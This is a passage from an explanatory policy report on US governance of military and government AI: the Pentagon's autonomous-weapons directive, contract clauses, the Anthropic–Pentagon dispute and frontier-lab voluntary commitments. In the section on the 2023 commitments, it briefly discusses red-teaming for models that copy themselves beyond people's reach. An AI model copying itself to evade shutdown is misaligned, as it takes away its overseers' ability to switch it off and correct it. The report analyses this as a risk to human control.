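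The judgment can come well before the attack. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the standard requires people to be involved in deciding "how, when, where, and why the weapon will be employed", but does not require manual control. Someone might assess an area, decide that the weapon is suitable and launch it, after which it can operate by itself. The directive's definitions support this reading, because if a person had to approve every target, no weapon could lawfully count as autonomous and senior officials would have nothing to review.

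The standard imposes some firm requirements. The armed forces must test weapons under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request more input from an operator. Its controls must show operators what it is doing and how to switch its functions on and off. Operators, as well as commanders, must take care and follow the law of war.

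Pentagon officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026 one told the news site NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive does not require this. The official may have been describing current practice, since Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed fully autonomous weapons for offense. But the Pentagon has not directly denied doing so, and it can change its practice without changing the directive.

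The 2023 directive also requires AI in weapons to follow five ethical principles that the defense secretary adopted in February 2020: it must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means that staff use appropriate judgment and care and remain answerable for the AI. "Governable" means, among other things, that the department can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. In the first section's terms, these two principles provide accountability and operator control, but neither requires case-by-case review.

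### Who approves an autonomous weapon

The first step is to decide whether a weapon needs senior review at all. The directive exempts four groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks that are very fast or come in large numbers, if they target only equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
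- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

Exempt weapons still have to meet the human judgment standard and go through testing and legal review. Pentagon purchasing rules must require officials to document the reason for an exemption both before formal development and before the weapon enters operational use. A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review if the military service developing it asks.

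Three officials must approve formal development of a weapon that is not exempt: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check whether the weapon is designed to allow appropriate human judgment, stay within the commander's limits on time and area, and account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also examine its protection against failures and tampering, the testing plans, a preliminary legal review and, if the weapon uses AI, the plans for following the ethical principles.

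The officials must approve the weapon in a second review before the service may field it. For this review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief, and the officials look for results instead of plans. Tests must have shown that trained people can exercise appropriate judgment with the weapon, and a full legal review must be complete. Engineers must be able to reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior, and the service must monitor it for changes that could cause failures.

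In cases of "urgent military need", any of these four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive sets no limit on how long a waiver lasts. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days after granting a waiver. The notice must identify the weapon and state the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration. An earlier act requires yearly reports to the committees through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

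### A loitering munition under the directive

Suppose the Army wants a new loitering munition, a small drone that carries a warhead and circles until it finds something to attack. A commander marks a 10-by-10-kilometer box on a map, sets a 40-minute limit and chooses "armored vehicles" as the target type. After launch, the munition has no radio link. It searches the box, picks a vehicle and dives into it.

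The directive applies to guided munitions "capable of automated target selection", so it covers this weapon. It excludes mines, even those triggered by a passing tank. The munition is autonomous because the commander has selected an area and a class of target, but no particular vehicle or formation. Changes to the design could alter that classification or make the weapon exempt.

| Version of the weapon | Category | Senior review |
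|---|---|---|
| Operator picks a tank on video; the munition follows and hits it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Operator picks one column of tanks; the munition chooses among them | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Munition attacks any armored vehicle in the box, but an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised | Yes |
| Munition attacks any armored vehicle in the box, with no radio link | Autonomous | Yes |
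| Weapon shoots down drones swarming toward a staffed base, and an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised | No |
| Drone finds and jams enemy radars without damaging them | Autonomous | No |

Adding a video link and a stop button would not exempt the Army's munition, because the exemptions for operator-supervised weapons cover only defense.

Before development, the three officials would have to decide whether choosing the box, the time limit and the target type lets the commander exercise enough judgment over the attack. They might ask whether 40 minutes is too long if civilians could drive into the box after launch, or whether the software can distinguish an armored ambulance from a troop carrier. Because the munition can't get more human input, it would also need a way to abandon its attack when the time runs out.

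Before fielding the munition, the Army would have to show that it works against an enemy using decoys and that commanders understand what the software can and can't recognize. If the officials approve, a commander can launch it without anyone approving the strike on a particular vehicle. Automation bias could still lead a commander to trust the software too much and draw the box too close to a town.

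If the Army later wanted the approved munition to attack supply trucks, or to operate in cities instead of open desert, the change would probably be substantial enough to require both reviews again. A software update that only improved its battery life would not require new reviews.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed the first version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). A 2017 amendment under Trump updated only titles and references. Kathleen Hicks signed the replacement as deputy secretary under Biden.

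| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main standard | Appropriate levels of human judgment | The same |
| Limits on each attack | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
| Approval before development | Under secretaries for policy and acquisition; chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and research; vice chairman |
| Approval before fielding | The same three officials | Under secretaries for policy and acquisition; vice chairman |
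| Exempt defensive weapons | Defend crewed bases and vehicles; may not select people as targets | May target only equipment; can also be located elsewhere or defend uncrewed vehicles |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles must not pick new targets | No separate rule |
| Risk to non-targets | No separate check | Checked before development |
| AI | No specific checks | Must follow the 2020 ethical principles |
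| Waiver | Could not cover the legal review | No exception for the legal review |

Two of the deletions probably matter less than they appear to. The 2012 rule on lost communications addressed a drone that starts choosing its own targets when the enemy jams its radio. Under the 2023 version, a drone designed to do that has an autonomous mode, so it loses the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons and normally needs senior review. The new waiver clause lets the deputy secretary excuse the senior officials from confirming that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. But a part of the directive that the waiver doesn't cover still requires the armed services to ensure that the review takes place.

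The revision widened the exemptions for defensive weapons and added more detailed checks for weapons that are not exempt. Neither version bans weapons that select people as targets, but both exclude lethal ones from the exemptions for autonomous systems, so those weapons need senior approval or a waiver.

### The revision Trump ordered in 2026

In NSPM-11, the White House gave the secretary of defense until September 3, 2026 to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The update is supposed to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. By early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text remained the latest available.

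The Pentagon could have finished the update without publishing it, although it cleared both earlier versions for public release. Since fiscal year 2024, a law has required it to brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, so if there is a new version, those committees should already know what it contains.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS he feared that the Pentagon would move too fast and that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. His concern about haste has some basis, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But the memo covered military AI in general and does not show that Hegseth plans to weaken this directive.

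Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the last update, in 2023, while at the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS that it was written to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to put reliability first. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that work, but human judgment serves purposes besides reliability. A munition could identify armored vehicles almost perfectly and still attack one whose crew was trying to surrender.

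Just Security recommends a narrower update that would keep the current structure and clarify the definitions, starting with how tightly an operator must define a specific target group. Without that clarification, a military service could call a broad category of targets a "group" and avoid the senior review by treating an autonomous weapon as semi-autonomous.

### Software that chooses targets for other weapons

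The directive covers weapon systems and expressly excludes other autonomous systems, so it is unclear how it applies to software that helps choose targets for missile or air strikes.

The armed forces already use such software on a large scale. NOTUS writes that Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US war in Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds, although many officers could have been reviewing targets at the same time. Early in the war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS does not say that AI selected the school, but the case shows how incorrect data can lead to a deadly strike even if the weapon works perfectly.

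A Just Security article argues that future autonomy may lie mainly outside the individual weapon, in AI that connects many weapons and sensors or works as an agent that plans an operation and proposes actions to a commander. A policy that treats each weapon separately could then miss the most important decisions. The article urges the Pentagon to state which of its categories these uses belong in.

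The Pentagon's position, an official told NOTUS, is that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". On that view, an officer who approves a target has selected it, and the software has only supplied information, as a map or an intelligence report would. Classifying all such software as weapons could also subject many ordinary planning tools to weapons testing.

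Counting the software as part of the weapon would not necessarily trigger the senior review. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows for technology that points out targets to an operator and ranks the selected ones. If an officer picks each target from the software's list, the software and missile together would be semi-autonomous and exempt from the review. The software would still have to meet the directive's standards for testing, training and clear controls. These might help guard against outdated data if the tests included old or contradictory records.

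The senior review matters more if the software sends coordinates straight to a missile. Together, the software and missile select and attack a target without an operator, which fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. But a program office that assessed them separately could decide that the software isn't a weapon, and that the missile isn't autonomous because it only flies to the coordinates it receives. The revised directive could prevent this by stating that a target chosen by software is not "selected by an operator".

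Even that would not settle the case of an officer who approves a long list of targets, spending only a few seconds on each. The officer has formally selected every target, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that the officer would miss some of the software's mistakes.

Other rules fill only part of the gap. Biden's 2024 framework would probably have treated much of this software as high-impact, but it appears to have lapsed when Trump issued NSPM-11. The 2020 principles are worded to cover all of the department's AI, and NSPM-11 requires testing and controllability, but neither sets a minimum time for an officer to consider a target.

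### The defense bill for fiscal year 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to turn the Pentagon's standard into law in its June 2026 draft of the annual defense bill. According to Liang, the draft kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and gave more detail about what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets.

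As Liang describes them, these rules would be a problem for the Army's invented munition, because nobody can supervise or stop it once it has no radio link. A version with a link and a stop button could comply without anyone approving each target. The draft therefore came closer to requiring that a human be able to stop every autonomous weapon than to requiring that a human approve every attack.

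The committee also wanted people to keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", an idea that Senator Mark Kelly had promoted. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes his provision as a way to keep authority over lethal force with humans. Responsibility differs from authority, however, because a commander can be responsible for a strike after the fact without having had the chance to prevent it. The draft's requirements on supervision and intervention matter for this reason.

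NOTUS reported that the Senate bill would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the military uses AI to plan attacks. The requirement would apply to targeting software whether or not it counts as a weapon, though the bill did not specify what that judgment should involve.

The draft would have written the senior review into law, so that a defense secretary could no longer abolish it by revising the directive. It would also have created a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have had to check that weapons worked against realistic enemies. But the Pentagon's budget request that year proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, which could have left it with far fewer staff to handle the added work.

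Negotiators had a compromise bill by December 8. It authorizes $1.141 trillion, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026). The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes in its research and testing title a section on "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed surface vessels. No section heading in that title mentions human judgment or the review of autonomous weapons. Such rules could still be elsewhere in the bill. Congress put its 2026 rule on reporting waivers, for example, in section 1061, outside the research provisions.

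The 2026 act also ordered a committee led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs to report on advanced AI, including safeguards for human decision-making, by January 31, 2027. As of the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence that the Pentagon had set up the committee.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a new military command to bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programs. Vincent obtained a one-page memo, dated November 30, that calls for initial operations by October 1, 2027 (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7.

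A new unified command needs authorization from Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft included permission for a similar "Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command", according to the committee's summary. If Congress does not pass the legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the November memo, so parts of the plan could still go ahead.

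The command's approved mission is to build and sustain low-cost uncrewed forces quickly and in large numbers. The mission statement does not mention human judgment, but Directive 3000.09 applies to the whole department and would bind the new command. Large numbers could make the directive's standard harder to meet. An officer can study the area before launching one munition, but may have to rely on software to plan where each of 500 goes.

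The directive may also need to change to cover the command. Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which could include buying and developing its own weapons. The directive currently requires the heads of the military services, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies to design weapons to allow for human judgment and to submit them for senior review. It does not list the command, which did not exist when the directive was written. The approval requirement would still apply to the command's autonomous weapons, but its commander would have no explicit duty to submit them until the Pentagon amends the list.

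## Contract terms and the dispute over who controls a purchased model

Directive 3000.09 binds the Pentagon and M-25-21 binds civilian agencies, but neither binds the companies that sell them AI. An agency can test, monitor or correct a purchased model only as far as its contract and the vendor's technology allow. Vendors' own terms may also forbid uses that the law permits. In 2026 a disagreement over two such limits led the Pentagon to label Anthropic, the company behind Claude, a national security risk.

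### What a contract has to let an agency do

In the invented example of the fraud tool that held a newly married woman's benefit payment, the agency has to run test claims through the tool to find out whether it mishandles changed surnames. To explain her score of 86, the agency needs a record of the data the tool used and the version that was running that day. To stop the harm, it has to be able to turn off the automatic hold without losing the rest of its payment system. If the vendor runs the tool on its own servers and the contract covers none of this, the agency still has its duties under M-25-21 but can't carry them out.

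OMB's first memo on buying AI, M-24-18, tied contracts to the 2024 minimum practices, and its replacement, M-25-22, ties them to the 2025 version. Both memos exclude national security systems.

| What the agency needs | M-24-18 (2024) | M-25-22 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| To test the AI | Enough access and time to test it in realistic conditions | Tests of proposed systems where practicable, then continued testing |
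| To monitor it | Regular evaluation, for example quarterly or twice a year | Regular monitoring of performance and risks |
| To learn of failures | For riskier uses, reports of serious incidents, generally within 72 hours | No fixed deadline |
| To learn of changes | Notice before the vendor adds AI features | The same |
| To understand it | Details of training data, testing and performance | Whatever the agency needs to meet the minimum practices |
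| To leave the vendor | Portable data and models, and help with the handover | The same |

Neither memo made an off switch a standard contract term. OMB's other memos require agencies to stop using a system that fails the minimum practices, which is easier when an agency has an alternative. The provisions on leaving a vendor therefore matter for oversight as well as for price.

M-24-18 had little chance to work because it began applying to solicitations in late March 2025 and OMB replaced it on April 3. The terms of its replacement, M-25-22, did not apply to new solicitations until about the start of October.

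In December 2025 OMB issued M-26-04, which carries out an order Trump signed that July against ideological bias in the models the government buys. The memo mostly covers the content of large language models' output, but it also requires vendors to disclose more to agencies, including their acceptable use policies. An agency should therefore know which uses a vendor forbids before it signs a contract. The memo does not require a person to review a model's output.

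### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which many agencies buy software. In March 2026 it published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that was more specific than OMB's memos. Vendors would have had to give the government a way to "implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". A system that reasoned through several steps or worked as an agent would have had to summarize those steps, explain why it sent a task to one model instead of another, and link to the material it used. If an agent handled a benefit claim from start to finish, a reviewer could use this record to see where it went wrong. But a summary can leave things out, so it is weaker evidence than a full log.

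The same draft gave the government an irrevocable license to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted. It barred the system from refusing a task on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but did not require the vendor to retrain the model. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) read this as limiting the filters and other guardrails that a vendor applies when a model answers a request.

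After industry objected, GSA dropped the broad license in its June redraft. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the redraft limited the license to the purposes in the contract and to features the vendor sells commercially. Suppose an agency buys a chatbot to draft letters about benefits and later wants to use it to compile profiles of protesters. The March draft would have allowed this if the profiling was lawful, while the June version would have required a new agreement with the vendor.

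GSA issued the final clause in the autumn as a "class deviation", a departure from its purchasing regulation that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, though contracting officers could use it earlier and may add it to existing contracts. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that a formal rulemaking with public comment would follow but had no date. Her list of the final changes does not include a return to the March license.

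The final clause lets the government run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and suspend a model "at any time". The June draft had tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. Vendors have seven days to report a change that materially weakens guardrails or makes answers less truthful, so an agency could use the altered model for a week before hearing about the change.

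The clause also overrides conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. But it covers only large language models and products built around them, so an agency buying a fraud tool that produces scores with an older kind of machine learning would have to negotiate its own terms under M-25-22.

### The two limits Anthropic would not drop

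Anthropic was an early and willing military supplier. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that it was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, later found that the company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers. Anthropic kept contractual bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the court's opinion at length.

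Amodei defended the limit on weapons by arguing that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no person involved, although he said such weapons may one day prove necessary. He supported the limit on surveillance because, he said, the law had fallen behind. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

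Even with Anthropic's limits in place, Claude reportedly helped plan strikes on Iran in the days after the dispute came to a head. Anthropic's limit on weapons covered those that act without a person, so it permitted software that suggests targets to an officer.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept. The Pentagon said it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or taking people out of targeting decisions, but it would not write Anthropic's limits into the contract in a form the company trusted. An Anthropic spokesperson said the last offer contained "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic refused on February 26.

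If the Pentagon did not plan to do either thing, the two limits would have restricted it little in the near term. It objected to a supplier having any say in how it used the model. Anthropic was asking for a promise that would still hold if the Pentagon changed its mind.

In response, the next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Anthropic received the notice by email on March 4. Two days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical and within 180 days.

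That period ended at the start of September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that on September 11 the Pentagon was still preparing to move the last of its classified work by October. The Pentagon badly wanted to leave and still needed more than six months, which shows why OMB wanted contracts to make leaving a vendor easier.

### Two laws and two court rulings

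The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the use of each in a different court. A 2018 procurement security act, which requires challenges to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. An older Pentagon procurement law refers to sabotage by an "adversary", and Anthropic challenged its use in a federal trial court in California.

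Anthropic won in California on August 27, when Judge Rita Lin set aside the designation under the older law. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says of the government's evidence that "the record is slim." *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the government had engaged in "unlawful retaliation". A central issue was whether the Pentagon had punished the company for speech that the First Amendment protects.

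The D.C. Circuit was more favorable to the Pentagon. In April a three-judge panel refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. At the hearing in May, two of the judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the vendor might be enough to justify it. "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," Judge Gregory Katsas said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every large language model is somewhat unpredictable, so that concern would apply equally to the models that replace Anthropic's.

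On September 25 the panel ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk in continued use of Claude by the department or its contractors. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The two rulings apply different statutes, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they are hard to reconcile on whether the Pentagon had good evidence.

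Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026) reports that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

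The case summary *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) lists the case as ongoing in November, and by early December there was no public sign that the D.C. Circuit had decided whether to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation under the 2018 act stands, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

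### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic, and published parts of it. The agreement allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. It adds that the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of US persons.

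The weapons clause is weaker than Anthropic's limit because it relies on the government's own rules. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target, so a weapon that passed the senior review could arguably comply with the clause. OpenAI has said that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed. If that reading is right, relaxing the directive later would not change what the contract allows. OpenAI also kept some practical control by running the models in the cloud with its own safety software and involving staff with security clearances.

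xAI also reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

### NSPM-11's answer

In June 2026, while the lawsuits continued, Trump set a general policy for national security agencies in NSPM-11. The agencies must use contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system they rely on. A vendor may make material changes if the government knows and approves.

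Under the memo, agency heads must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). They can terminate "for default" or "for convenience". A company terminated for default may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement and has the default on its record, whereas one terminated for convenience generally recovers its costs for the work it has done.

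"Pattern of conduct" is vague. Remotely shutting down a system during an operation would clearly be inconsistent with the policy, though a single shutdown might not be a pattern. Crowell & Moring thinks the clause is aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Nguyen and Horowitz likewise describe it as largely a response to Anthropic. On that reading, a vendor that repeatedly asked for limits in negotiations could lose its existing contracts, even if it had never interfered with a system. A company without a contract has none to lose under the clause, but it would have little chance of winning one.

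### Who can stop a system, and what it may be used for

Nguyen separates the question of who controls a deployed system from what the system may lawfully do. A company can have power over one without the other, though people often confuse the two.

| Arrangement | Can the vendor stop the system? | Who decides what it is for? |
|---|---|---|
| Written limits, with the model on government servers | No; it can complain, sue or end the contract | Vendor and government, by agreement |
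| All lawful uses, with the model on the vendor's servers | Yes, by cutting off access | Government, until the vendor objects |
| Refusals trained into the model | Not directly, but the model may decline a task | Partly the vendor, in advance |
| NSPM-11's policy | No | Government, within the law |

The first row is closest to Anthropic's position. The company has denied that it could switch off or alter a model already running on the Pentagon's classified systems. If that is true, a ban on mass surveillance would have worked like any other contractual promise, and Anthropic might never have learned if the Pentagon had broken it.

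One can agree with Anthropic about surveillance and still see a good case for the no-disable clause. A commander who relies on a model to track incoming drones needs it to keep working even if there is a billing dispute, the vendor is hacked or its chief executive has a change of mind. But the clause also removes a safeguard. If a vendor discovered that an update had made its model misread coordinates, it could not disable or materially change the model without approval, even though the vendor often knows the model best. The government would need its own people to receive the vendor's warning and act on it quickly.

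The clause does not specify what the government may do with a system that nobody else can stop. NSPM-11 forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but that ban does not cover Amodei's example, because buying the records is legal. The memorandum leaves the rules on autonomous weapons to the revision of Directive 3000.09.

### Who should decide

The case for the Pentagon rests on democratic authority. Voters elect the president, the Senate confirms the defense secretary, and both answer to Congress and the courts, while nobody elects the head of an AI company. If each vendor wrote its own rules of war, an officer using four models in one operation might face four definitions of "autonomous" and have no time to consult a lawyer. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement by the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argues that Judge Lin gave too little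 weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". Another company might also set worse limits. For example, a vendor with business in China could refuse to let its model help defend Taiwan.

The opposing argument is that the law sometimes requires little. The president can revoke an executive order, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. Secrecy also makes it hard for anyone harmed by classified surveillance to sue. A contract may then be the only written limit that the executive branch can't change alone. Suppliers also know where their products fail, and it is normal for an aircraft maker to refuse to certify an engine above a certain temperature.

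The engine comparison fits one of Anthropic's limits much better than the other. The Pentagon could test whether a model is reliable enough to choose targets, a technical question, under the senior review that its directive already requires. Whether the government should assemble profiles of millions of Americans is a political choice in which Anthropic has no special expertise. A vendor's limit is also weak protection against such profiling, since the vendor can loosen it and the government can buy from another company, as it did.

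Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. Few on Anthropic's side deny that the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought another model. The supply-chain-risk designation is harder to defend, because it reached beyond the Pentagon's own purchases to what its contractors could use. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widened the definition of a supply-chain risk and left contractors uncertain. If a supplier could be treated as a security threat for insisting on a contract term, it has a strong reason not to ask for one, including a term that would protect the agency's own staff.

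Nguyen would leave the decision to Congress, which could write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law and define it. Horowitz also wants Congress to watch closely, and doubts that the country gains from losing one of its leading AI companies. Congress needs to know how agencies use the models they buy in order to legislate well. On November 20, 2026, Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House immediately about congressional requests related to their work with the executive branch. According to Crowell & Moring, contractors must also withhold communications from Congress if the White House or the contracting agency decides that executive privilege covers them.

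## Voluntary commitments by frontier developers

A contract governs only what a developer sells to the government. For the developer's other work, including models it trains but never releases, the White House has relied mainly on promises. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, made one set of promises under Biden in July 2023 and another under Trump in September 2026. In 2023 they agreed to specific steps against a wide range of risks, only some of which involved human control. The 2026 promises are mostly about control. Each company agreed to monitor its models and have others check that the monitoring works.

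### The commitments of July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of voluntary commitments on July 21, 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024, for a total of sixteen. Elon Musk's xAI, which launched in July 2023, did not join.

The White House published eight commitments in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Some specify a method or a list of subjects, while others state little more than an aim.

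| Commitment | How specific it is | Does it concern human control? |
|---|---|---|
| Test models by red-teaming, with help from independent experts | Lists subjects to test, but no passing standard | Partly; the subjects include models that copy themselves |
| Share information on risks with governments and other companies | Calls for a forum or similar body; leaves open what to share and when | Partly; covers attempts to get around safeguards |
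| Protect unreleased model weights | Limits access to staff who need it; requires a program against insider threats | Indirectly |
| Encourage outsiders to report flaws | Suggests bounties, contests or prizes | Indirectly |
| Help people recognize AI-generated audio and images | Names watermarks and records of origin; no deadline | No |
| Publish reports on models' abilities and limits | Lists what the reports should contain | Indirectly |
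| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | Vague | No |
| Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | Very vague | No |

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The testers had to consider whether a model could copy itself and what it could do when connected to tools or physical equipment. Both matter for human control, since people can't easily switch off a model that has copied itself to a computer they don't know about. But the companies did not commit to any particular response to a bad result. A company could find that its model sometimes copied itself, publish the finding and still release the model without breaking the commitment.

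Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the stolen copy. The commitment to protect weights was among the most specific of the eight. An inspector could have checked it by asking who had access and why, but no inspector had that job.

The commitments on particular models, such as those on red-teaming and public reports, applied only to models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", which in July 2023 meant models like GPT-4 and Claude 2. The text did not make clear whether this threshold would rise with the industry. A threshold fixed at the 2023 level would soon have covered most large new models, while a rising one would have exempted a powerful model from these commitments if it was slightly weaker than the best of its rivals. The companies intended to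 keep their commitments until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

### How the companies scored

Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured compliance in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They wrote a detailed rubric for the eight commitments and scored all sixteen companies based on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%.

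The companies scored especially low on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and the other five averaged a little over half. Even a fairly precise commitment can therefore produce almost no public evidence that companies are keeping it.

A company that protects its weights well could still score zero, because security teams have good reason not to describe their defenses in public. Wang and colleagues see this as a weakness in the pledge, since the companies never promised to show how they were complying. They recommend that companies disclose how they comply without being asked, in a form that others can verify.

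The rubric also had to add details to vague commitments, so a company could keep a promise as it understood it and still lose points. The sixteen companies also ran very different businesses, and a software company that builds products on another developer's model may have little to report about securing model weights.

The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed what companies did. OpenAI had published a report on GPT-4's risks and testing in March 2023, four months before it promised to publish such reports, so some of its high score may reflect what it was already doing. The pledge may have had more effect on cooperation between companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, five days after promising to establish or join such a body.

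### Who signed the accord of September 29, 2026

Trump's counterpart to these commitments, which he posted on Truth Social on September 29, 2026, is much shorter, with one page of text and one of signatures. Reports give it two titles, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists six companies that signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mark Zuckerberg signed for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, chief executive Sundar Pichai for Google and president Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Trump also signed, making seven signatures. Some reports list Musk's company as SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026.

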